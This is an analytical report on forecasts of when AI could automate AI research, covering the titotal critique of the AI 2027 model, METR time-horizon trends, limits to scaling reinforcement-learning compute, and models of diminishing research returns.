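In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. One of its main targets was the particular superexponential curve, which nobody had derived from data or theory. In every simulation, Lifland and Jurkovic had made each doubling take 10% less time than the last, so a first doubling of 4.5 months guarantees an infinite horizon after 45 months.

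The limit depends only on the initial doubling time and the shrinkage, not on the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. With that change, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

With Lifland's median settings, starting from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. These would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but they delay the superexponential curve by only eight months.

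The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which followed in late 2025, says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a less capable AI belongs further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower. This answers the nanosecond test, but it also means that the measured horizon alone is almost no help in predicting when the curve reaches infinity. To use the curve, a forecaster also needs to know how long a doubling takes at a particular horizon and how fast that time is shrinking there.

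titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with past data. Once AI's help with research was included, the superexponential curve fitted METR's historical measurements badly, and the exponential curve fitted only loosely. The model also implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its speed without any AI, which makes no sense because the lowest possible value should be 1.

The AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug. The code interpolated the total research speed when it should have interpolated only the extra speed from AI. If AI multiplied research speed by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the correct value halfway was 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Fixing the bug delayed Lifland's median by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit the earliest models worse. The group acknowledged that the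 good fit was partly luck, since nobody had checked it before publication.

Even a good fit would not have settled much, because curves with very different forecasts can fit the same data. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. One was the kind of superexponential used in AI 2027, with an initial doubling time of 4.6 months and each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. In the other, the doublings also got shorter, but the horizon never became infinite. Both matched the data closely, but for 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second gave a horizon of a few months.

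Lifland and Jurkovic had also suggested that growth would look more superexponential after accounting for companies now releasing models sooner after training. As titotal pointed out, this adjustment has the opposite effect. If older models waited longer before release, they were finished earlier than METR's chart suggests, so recent progress has been slower than it looks. The AI Futures Project now considers its argument mistaken.

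titotal also objected to a graph on the AI 2027 website that people had been using to compare new models with the forecast. Its curve did not come from the simulations. The group later found that the curve didn't match its own caption either, because of another coding error. It apologised, but replied that a typical curve from the actual model predicted lower horizons in 2025, so the new models would have looked like better support for fast progress on the correct graph.

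Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, following suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. In the revision, growth is superexponential from the start in 25% of simulations, and in most of the others it switches from exponential to superexponential at a longer time horizon. This change delayed the median by five months, and accounting for uncertainty about how fast doubling times shrink delayed it by another month. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which a later section covers, had a larger effect. Together, the revisions and the bug fix moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

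titotal was unconvinced by the delayed switch. If growth is still exponential today, the recent speed-up in METR's data can't be evidence for it, so the whole case has to rest on the conceptual arguments. The AI Futures Project largely accepts this. Its reply says that the recent data are weak evidence for superexponential growth and that the conceptual arguments matter more. The group came out of the exchange with more confidence in the assumption, and thinks it should have given superexponential growth more than 45% in the first place.

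titotal's most damaging points were about the fixed 10% and the poor checks against past data, and the group changed its model in response to such problems. The more basic criticism, that the data can't identify the curve, still stands.

### How far the assumption moves the dates

In the AI Futures Model, Lifland gives superexponential growth a 90% chance. The doubling difficulty growth factor controls this growth. It is the effective compute needed for one doubling, measured in orders of magnitude, divided by the amount needed for the previous doubling. Lifland's median estimate of the factor is 0.92.

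To choose the factor, he first estimated the relative difficulty of various increases in the horizon, without looking at what factor his estimates implied. He then looked for a value that roughly matched them. No single value matched well, because his estimates implied less acceleration at short horizons and more at long ones. He also gave some weight to past data, which made a value as low as 0.7 seem too aggressive. The chosen value is still a judgement, though this is a sensible way to make it explicit.

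Kwa found that changing this factor could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That range is much wider than the differences in the table above, where the exponential curve reaches 100 work-years only 29 months after the steepest one. This is probably partly because compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030 in the AI Futures Model. A steep curve reaches the required horizon before the slowdown has much effect, but an exponential one may still have many doublings left by then, each taking longer because effective compute is growing more slowly.

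Kokotajlo reported a smaller but still large effect in December 2025. When he replaced his superexponential trend with an exponential one and kept his other settings, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Most of that delay disappeared when he assumed that the doubling time would stay at about four months, which matches the trend since 2024. The exponential version then gave 2030.

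A forecast can give an early date without assuming superexponential growth. Kwa leaves it out of his model to be conservative and still gets a median of 2032 for AI doing 99% of AI research. This milestone leaves a small fraction of the work to humans, but the result shows that exponential trends can bring very large changes within a decade. Dates before about 2029 depend more heavily on superexponential growth, unless the required time horizon is short.

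In the AXRP interview, Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well, predict that the horizon becomes infinite in 2045 instead of 2027, and have just as legitimate a forecast. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend they agree more about how to extrapolate. He named the shape of the curve and the disagreement about the required horizon as the two biggest limitations of forecasting with time horizons.

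### What the measurements can show about curvature

METR's data show that horizons have almost certainly grown faster since 2024 than before. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), describes growth as rising from roughly threefold per year before 2024 to tenfold per year since.

A curve with steadily shrinking doubling times would produce this pattern, but so would two straight lines that meet around 2024. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein favoured the two lines. He guessed, with low confidence, that growth was still exponential but had moved to a four-month doubling time. He also warned that fitting lines to separate periods is "pretty sketchy" with only 10 or 15 data points.

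Kokotajlo also doubted that the speed-up was the start of a superexponential curve, though he expects one eventually. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including ones that should not grow superexponentially. A change that affects many benchmarks at once is more likely to come from faster growth in the inputs than from anything special about long tasks. He thought the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which the next section examines, was a plausible cause. He considered it possible but unlikely that METR's chart already showed the start of the rise towards infinity.

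The measurements from 2026 fit a straight line slightly better than a curve. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same as METR reported in November on its new tasks. The longest measured horizon had meanwhile grown from about five hours to 27, or 2.4 doublings. With an $r$ of 0.9, the doubling time should have fallen by about a fifth over that range. There is no sign that it did, but the tasks changed in between, and a drop that small is within the uncertainty of METR's estimates.

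The whole period since early 2025 is also too short for a clear test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes, and the best public models reached 27 hours about 21 months later. An exponential curve through those two points has a constant doubling time of 4.2 months. A superexponential curve with an $r$ of 0.9 also fits them if its doubling time falls from 5.1 months to 3.0. Halfway through the period, the two curves differ by only about 25%, while the upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released around that time, was more than 12 times the lower end.

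The curves separate soon after that. By November 2027, the exponential curve gives a horizon of about 200 hours and the superexponential one about 770. A fourfold difference should be detectable, at least if several models show it. But METR would need tasks that take people between one and five months of full-time work, and enough of them for the best models to fail some. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up on measuring horizons by 2027, because the cost of building tasks and timing people rises so steeply with task length. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether the horizon was heading for infinity or still doubling at a steady rate.

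## Whether reinforcement-learning compute can sustain the fast trend

Time horizons on METR's tasks doubled about every seven months before 2024 and have doubled every three to four months since. The usual explanation is that companies found a new way to use compute, reinforcement learning, and expanded it very quickly. If that expansion has to end soon, the fast trend may end with it, and forecasts that extend the trend would put the automation of AI research too early.

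### Training on tasks that a program can check

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Developers don't have to show the model how to do a task, but they do have to supply the task and a reliable way to check the result. Companies have therefore concentrated on mathematics and programming.

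This would plausibly lengthen time horizons. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. Most text shows finished work without the false starts behind it, so pre-training teaches recovery from mistakes only indirectly. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes and succeeds only if it recovers from them. Small improvements in recovery can lengthen the horizon a lot. In the last section's example, correcting 99% of mistakes instead of 90% made it ten times longer.

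The timing also fits. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without much more training compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. For METR's horizon, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a pair of straight lines described the data best, with one line for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2 that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because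 companies did not aim their reinforcement learning at that kind of test, but WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Companies expanded reinforcement learning in the same few months that they began to let models reason at length and use more compute per answer, and the benchmark data can't separate these causes. The effect was also smaller than some people expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He estimated a doubling time of 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, which is faster progress but without any very large jumps.

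### Why the boost might happen only once

OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1 and released it four months after o1's full version. Total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out that reinforcement-learning compute could not keep growing so much faster than the total for long.

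Companies could expand reinforcement learning so fast because they started from very little. DeepSeek used about $1 million of compute to train its R1 model with reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about 20% as much as pre-training its base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the figure was below 1%.

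Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and this share grows tenfold a year while total compute grows fourfold.

| | Total training compute | Reinforcement-learning compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| After 1 year | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| After 1.7 years | 1,060 | 530 | 50% |
| After 2 years | 1,600 | 1,600 | 100% |

Reinforcement learning's share of the company's compute reaches half after 1.7 years and could at most double from there. But the company still needs compute for pre-training, so growth in reinforcement-learning compute has to slow from fortyfold a year to roughly fourfold.

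Scaling up reinforcement learning also takes a larger increase in total training compute as its share of the total grows. If that share is $s$, multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by $k$ while holding the rest fixed multiplies the total by $1 + (k-1)s$. A tenfold increase raises the total by 9% when the share is 1%, but multiplies it by 5.5 when the share is half. If the company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, a 5.5-fold increase would take almost 15 months.

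Suppose that reinforcement-learning compute grew tenfold every four months, and that its growth beyond that of total compute explains the whole difference between a seven-month doubling time for the horizon and a 3.6-month one. Reinforcement-learning compute then doubled about eight more times a year than total compute did, and the horizon doubled 1.6 more times a year than before. Each extra doubling of the horizon therefore took roughly a 30-fold increase in the ratio of reinforcement-learning compute to total compute. Once reinforcement learning's share of compute stops growing, models keep the longer horizon they have gained, but the horizon goes back to doubling every seven months.

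In early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, which described horizons as growing tenfold a year, used this argument to forecast that growth would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by 2027. Even then, two years of faster growth would have made horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate.

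By the end of 2025 there were signs that AI companies would soon be unable to expand reinforcement learning without substantially raising the total cost of training. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July suggested that the company had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a paper from November 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. He estimated that reinforcement-learning compute had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

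### How much more reinforcement learning buys

The one-off boost depends on growth in compute. A company might also get more out of each unit of it, so the relation between reinforcement-learning compute and performance matters. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (an hour of work by one AI chip) measuring it and fitted this curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

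$R$ is the share of test problems the model solves after training with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share it solved before training. $A$ is the ceiling that $R$ approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. A fit to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

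They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. Calculating the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and some methods that looked best on small compute budgets did worse on large ones.

The ceiling applies to a fixed model trained on a fixed set of problems. In the main experiments, the model trained repeatedly on the same 53,000 mathematics problems. Scores on a fixed test also have to level off because they can't exceed 100%. The time horizon has no such maximum, and companies can keep adding harder tasks to the training. The curve is therefore evidence that companies will need new tasks, not that more reinforcement learning will stop working.

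A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits most runs as well as the S-shaped curve does, since few runs get far enough to level off. Both curves gave reliable predictions for mathematics at up to twice the compute they were fitted on, but less reliable ones for coding and planning, which are closer to METR's tasks. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles in six months, so neither curve can support a forecast over several years.

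Ord argues that scaling reinforcement learning yields poor returns. OpenAI published two charts with o1 that show its score on a mathematics competition, one against reinforcement-learning compute and one against the compute used for each answer. A hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The training curve for o3 has a similar slope, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. By a rougher chain of estimates, Ord concludes that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He expected one or two more jumps from scaling it 10 or 100 times, after which further gains would take much more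 compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts with little detail, and that methods have probably improved since. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of an older standard method on comparable tests. If companies have doubled the slope since o1, Ord's factor of 10,000 becomes 100. Those tests used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, so the comparison shows only that the slope can change. That is still a problem for the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the cost.

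### Less feedback from longer tasks

Longer tasks make the compute problem worse. If a program only reports success or failure, and the model succeeds with probability $p$, one attempt provides on average

$$I = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when the model succeeds half of the time. When it succeeds 1% of the time, an attempt provides only 0.08 bits.

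The formula doesn't depend on the length of the attempt. A model that writes 1,000 tokens to answer a question and a model that writes a million to finish a software project both get at most one bit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, uses a million tokens as a reasonable guess for tasks at the limit of what models could then do. He estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training, where the model learns a little from every token in the text.

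A constant disadvantage of this kind would make reinforcement learning need more compute, but it wouldn't make returns diminish faster, because it shifts the whole curve to the right without flattening it. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a similar result from Hilton and colleagues (2023), that longer tasks change the coefficient in the scaling law for reinforcement learning but not the exponent. But a company that wants horizons to keep growing has to keep moving to longer tasks, so the disadvantage keeps growing too.

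Suppose the number of tokens per attempt grows in proportion to the time horizon, which now grows about tenfold a year. While reinforcement-learning compute was growing by a factor of 40 or more a year, a company could run more attempts at the longest tasks each year. If that compute grows only fourfold a year, the number of such attempts falls by 60% a year. Using less compute per token would offset some of this decline, and so would skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones.

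### More varied tasks and larger models

Companies can get more from reinforcement learning by changing how they expand the training data, as well as by adding chips. The 2026 paper *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* compared three ways of expanding the training data for agents: adding environments (the software settings an agent works in), adding tasks within an environment, and collecting more attempts at each task. New environments improved performance most and additional attempts least, for every model and subject tested. Dividing a budget according to these results gave up to 1.7 times as much improvement per unit of compute as the common practice of adding attempts. This gain is useful but modest, about the same as five months of growth in total compute.

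A wider variety of training problems could keep progress going after compute growth slows, but it is uncertain whether companies can produce enough of them. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that suitable problems are limited and that diverse new ones may be hard to write or generate. Grading programs that give partial credit, such as one point for each test that software passes, also provide more than one bit per attempt, but they give the model more ways to earn points without completing the task.

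Larger models get more from the same training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a much larger model overtook a small one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models to plan trips using tools. Going from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, raised the success rate by 15.8 percentage points under one scoring scheme. These models are tiny by current standards, but *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size rises with compute along a power law. This suggests that companies should expand pretraining and reinforcement learning together once both are expensive.

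Anthropic may have done this with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, calculates that the model delivered about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's own capability index. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. He thinks the two most likely explanations for the jump are an unusually large training run and chance. If the training run was the cause, this would be another one-off boost, because a company can't make its models five times larger every few months.

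Fast progress may consist of one such boost after another. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown, but it also notes that companies got the gains of 2024 and 2025 without increasing total compute any faster than before, and that progress may therefore depend less on compute than forecasters had thought. The post names better tools and continual learning as possible sources of further gains. A forecaster who extends the 3.6-month trend for several years is in effect assuming that new methods will arrive soon enough to sustain it, though nobody can predict when they will.

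### Whether higher running costs explain the longer horizons

Reinforcement learning improves a model's performance with a given amount of reasoning, and it also lets the model make good use of much more reasoning. The second effect seems to be larger on some tests. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it was probably built on. The newer model was moderately better with the same number of tokens, but most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

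This has led some people to suspect that companies are achieving longer horizons by spending more on running their models. A company pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model, so horizon growth that depended on ever more reasoning would soon become expensive.

Higher running costs are only part of the explanation. Epoch AI points out that earlier models couldn't do many of METR's tasks however much compute they used per answer. METR checks whether each model had a sufficient token budget, so token limits are unlikely to explain the older models' short horizons.

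Longer tasks also need more steps. A 27-hour task contains about 32 times as much human work as a 50-minute one, so even an equally efficient agent would cost about 32 times as much to run. It is more useful to compare that cost with a person's pay for the same task. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that Claude Code could do an hour of coding for about $0.30, while a person would cost $30. At that ratio, running costs could rise many times over before they limited what agents can do.

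The cost of a given level of ability also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, for roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in running costs would disappear in one and a half to two years. Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

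### The forecast slowdown and the measurements of 2026

In May 2025, Epoch AI suggested that reinforcement-learning compute could catch up with total training compute within a year, and that progress might slow after that. The slowdown has not appeared in the growth of METR's time horizons. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, about the same as in 2024 and 2025.

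The individual horizons are less clear. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. A year of seven-month doublings would have raised the record to about 16 hours, and a year of 3.6-month doublings to about 50. METR's actual figure was 27. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, which would suggest the slowdown had already happened, but starting from the lower end of that model's confidence interval gives less than four. The tasks also changed in between. The fitted growth rate deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on one or two uncertain points, but it averages over all the models in the fit, so a slowdown that began in the second half of 2026 would hardly affect it yet.

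Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizons grew fast while companies expanded reinforcement learning, then slowed to their earlier trend after o3. Todd also found Claude Opus 4.6 on or slightly below the recent trend at 80%, although above it at 50%. The evidence was a few data points in early 2026.

If the fast trend did continue through 2026, the compute-share argument could still be right that there is a limit, but have placed it too early. Companies don't publish the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped growing. Better environments and larger models could also have made up for slower growth in compute. AI's own help with research could have done so too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark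 progress has sped up 1.9-fold since that month, for reasons that remain uncertain.

The two sides expect different rates of growth in 2027. If the boost is ending, the doubling time should lengthen towards seven months. A full year at that rate would bring the 27-hour horizon to about 90 hours in November 2027, and it would reach one work-year in mid-2030. Growth could fall below the old rate if Ord is right that gains from larger pre-training runs had already stalled. If better tasks and methods can replace growth in compute, the horizon should be about 270 hours in November 2027 and reach a work-year in autumn 2028.

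They also differ about where progress will be slow. If training on checkable tasks is the main cause of the fast trend, AI should keep lagging at tasks that are hard to check. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined and slow to confirm. The time horizon could then keep doubling every 3.6 months without AI getting much closer to replacing researchers. Those who expect training environments to become more varied should expect this lag to shrink.

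A return to seven-month doublings would not prove that the boost from reinforcement learning had ended, because a slowdown in total compute would look the same on METR's chart. Continued fast growth in time horizons would be more informative, but only if a company also disclosed that its reinforcement-learning compute was growing no faster than the rest of its training compute.

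## Research labour, experiment compute and diminishing returns

Once a company's reinforcement-learning compute grows no faster than the rest of its compute, it needs research into better methods to keep up the fast trend. AI already does some of that research. If coding AIs doubled a company's research effort, its software might improve twice as fast from then on, or it might improve faster for a year or two and then return to its old pace. Forecasts of full automation can differ by years depending on which outcome the forecaster assumes.

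### What a doubling of research effort buys

The models describe research with Jones's equation:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R\,S^{1-\beta}$$

Software efficiency $S$ grows at a rate of $R/S^{\beta}$, where $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

If $\beta$ is zero, the growth rate is $R$. A company that permanently doubles its research effort will improve its software twice as fast from then on. If its software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year, it will now grow 25-fold a year.

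If $\beta$ is 0.5, the growth rate is $R/\sqrt{S}$, and research effort has to grow 2.2-fold a year to keep software efficiency growing 5-fold a year. Suppose a company keeping up that pace doubles its research effort, then continues to increase it 2.2-fold a year. At first its software improves twice as fast, but the company also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Its software is 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been after one year, and 3.2 times as efficient after two. This gain never exceeds fourfold, because at that point $\sqrt{S}$ would be twice as high, which would cancel the doubling of $R$ and return growth to 5-fold a year.

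In general, the doubling eventually raises $S$ by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the effect on a company whose software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year.

| $\beta$ | Growth in $R$ that keeps $S$ growing 5-fold a year | Eventual gain in $S$ from doubling $R$ | The gain as progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 0.3 | 1.6-fold a year | 10-fold | 17 months |
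| 0.5 | 2.2-fold a year | 4-fold | 10 months |
| 1 | 5-fold a year | 2-fold | 5 months |

As AI systems improve, they raise research effort further, and each additional doubling of effort brings another lead of the same size. But when $\beta$ is above zero, AI speeds up progress only while its contribution keeps growing. If that contribution levels off, however large it is, the growth rate eventually returns to what it was before.

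### Combining people and chips

Research effort depends on both labour and experiment compute. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists use for output that needs several inputs:

$$R = L^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

$L$ is labour and $C$ is compute. Doubling labour multiplies $R$ by $2^{\alpha}$, no matter how scarce compute is.

The AI Futures Model uses a more general form with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

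$$R = \left[a\,C^{\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $a$ is the weight on compute, and $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form. When $\rho$ is negative, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one increasingly limits research. The AI Futures Project's median for $\rho$ is about −0.15. Sceptics of very fast AI progress have used a figure of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, as a guide.

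The next table keeps one input fixed, multiplies the other, and shows how much research speeds up if both have equal weight.

| Increase in the other input | Cobb-Douglas | CES, $\rho = -0.15$ | CES, $\rho = -0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 13 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 46 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 102 | 5.7 |

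With unlimited compute and a fixed staff, Cobb-Douglas gives unlimited research, while the CES form with $\rho$ at −0.15 gives about 100 times as much research as before. Lifland told Kwa that he rejected Cobb-Douglas because he found the unlimited result implausible. Kwa uses Cobb-Douglas and is less bothered by this result. In his note for METR, he guesses that a company with infinite compute could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, which would already be a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times. It might then take only months to develop algorithms that would otherwise take people billions of years.

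This dispute is partly about a case that never arises, because no company will have infinite compute. The reverse case matters much more for forecasting, because AI could soon supply enormous amounts of labour while the number of chips grows at its usual pace. The table also applies to that case. Cobb-Douglas and the mild CES form differ by less than a factor of 1.5 for imbalances up to 100-fold, but by a factor of more than 20 at a million-fold.

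The full AI Futures Model raises experiment compute to the power 0.65 before combining it with coding labour. It also takes roughly the square root of coding labour first, because a thousand programmers working in parallel don't get a thousand times as much done. It then multiplies the combined result by research taste to get $R$. The project's 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold, so the ceiling on this speedup is almost unconstrained.

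### What AI 2027 left out

The original AI 2027 timelines model did not include experiment compute. It also assumed that $\beta$ was zero, so an AI that doubled the speed of software research also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The AI Futures Project writes that it had not realised this and has since corrected it.

Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace and requires only software progress. If AI doubles research effort today and never helps any more than that, the milestone arrives in two years when $\beta$ is zero, in about two years and ten months when $\beta$ is 0.3, and in about three years and two months when $\beta$ is 0.5.

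In December 2025 the group broke down the difference between its old and new forecasts. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth in time horizons in both models, the old AI 2027 model forecasts a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new AI Futures Model forecasts one in December 2031.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI assistance before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
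| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |

Diminishing returns account for part of the two years in the first row. The rest comes from lower estimates of how much AI helps on the way to the milestone. About half of that reduction comes from correcting the interpolation bug found during the exchange with titotal, and the other half from replacing a more optimistic method.

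Measured 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's median settings predicted, but this accounts for only about 0.6 years of the last row. Nearly all the rest of the five years comes from changed views about how research works or how fast its inputs will grow. Lifland's May 2025 revision of the old model had already improved the treatment of diminishing returns, and that change explains most of the roughly 12 months of delay not explained by the other 2025 corrections.

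This undercuts the reading of the 2027 date as a direct extrapolation of the METR trend. The forecasters had overlooked a missing exponent in their model, and that error alone changed the date by about a year. It could be corrected only because they had published the model in enough detail for the error to be located.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa built his simpler model and wrote it up in about 15 hours. It has two equations:

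$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E_{50}]\big)$$

In the first equation, $L$ is human labour, which people concentrate on the fraction $1-f$ of research tasks that AI can't do. In the second, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that METR fits to success rates, $CS$ is effective compute, and $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The automation velocity $v$ sets how quickly $f$ rises. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of $e^{1/v}$ to take AI from 50% of the tasks to 73%.

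Kwa's inputs are educated guesses taken from other models and from asking people. Where the table gives a range, each simulation draws a value from it.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of $S$ in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| $f$ in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| $1/v$, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| $\alpha + \zeta$, returns to all inputs together | 0.8 to 1 |
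| $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$, labour's share | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour $L$ | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute $C$ | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The model is deliberately conservative. It leaves out superexponential growth and full automation, and Kwa assumes that tasks can't substitute for each other at all, so a company can't make up for a task that AI does badly by doing more of what AI does well. (The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution.) The exception is the Cobb-Douglas form, with which the model predicts automation sooner than it would with the CES form.

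A hand calculation comes close to the model's median date of 2032 for 99% automation. With $f$ set to 0.375 and $1/v$ to 2.85, each the middle of its range, AI needs about two million times today's effective compute to do 99% of the tasks. If effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, it will reach that level in autumn 2031. Diminishing returns and the slower growth of staff and chips after 2029 add about a year.

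By 2035, research output in the model is 300 to 3,000 times its early 2026 level, and software efficiency has risen at least 1,000-fold. Most of this growth comes from increased compute. With mid-range exponents, going from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies human labour per task by about 60. This raises research effort only 2.4-fold, because $\alpha$, the exponent on labour, is about 0.2. Growth in compute over the same years raises research effort more than 30-fold.

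The small exponent also means that AI can't keep progress accelerating by itself in this model. Near full automation, a 1% rise in software efficiency adds about $\alpha v$ percent to research effort, but maintaining the pace of progress requires $\beta$ percent more effort. Even the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give 0.23 for $\alpha v$, compared with 0.3 for $\beta$, so software progress would slow if companies stopped adding chips and people.

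The AI Futures Model does allow such a runaway if research taste improves fast enough, as effective compute grows, to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With the median settings, taste improves slightly too slowly. It doubles about 0.25 times for every doubling of effective compute, while $\beta$ is a little over 0.3, so each doubling of AI's overall speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

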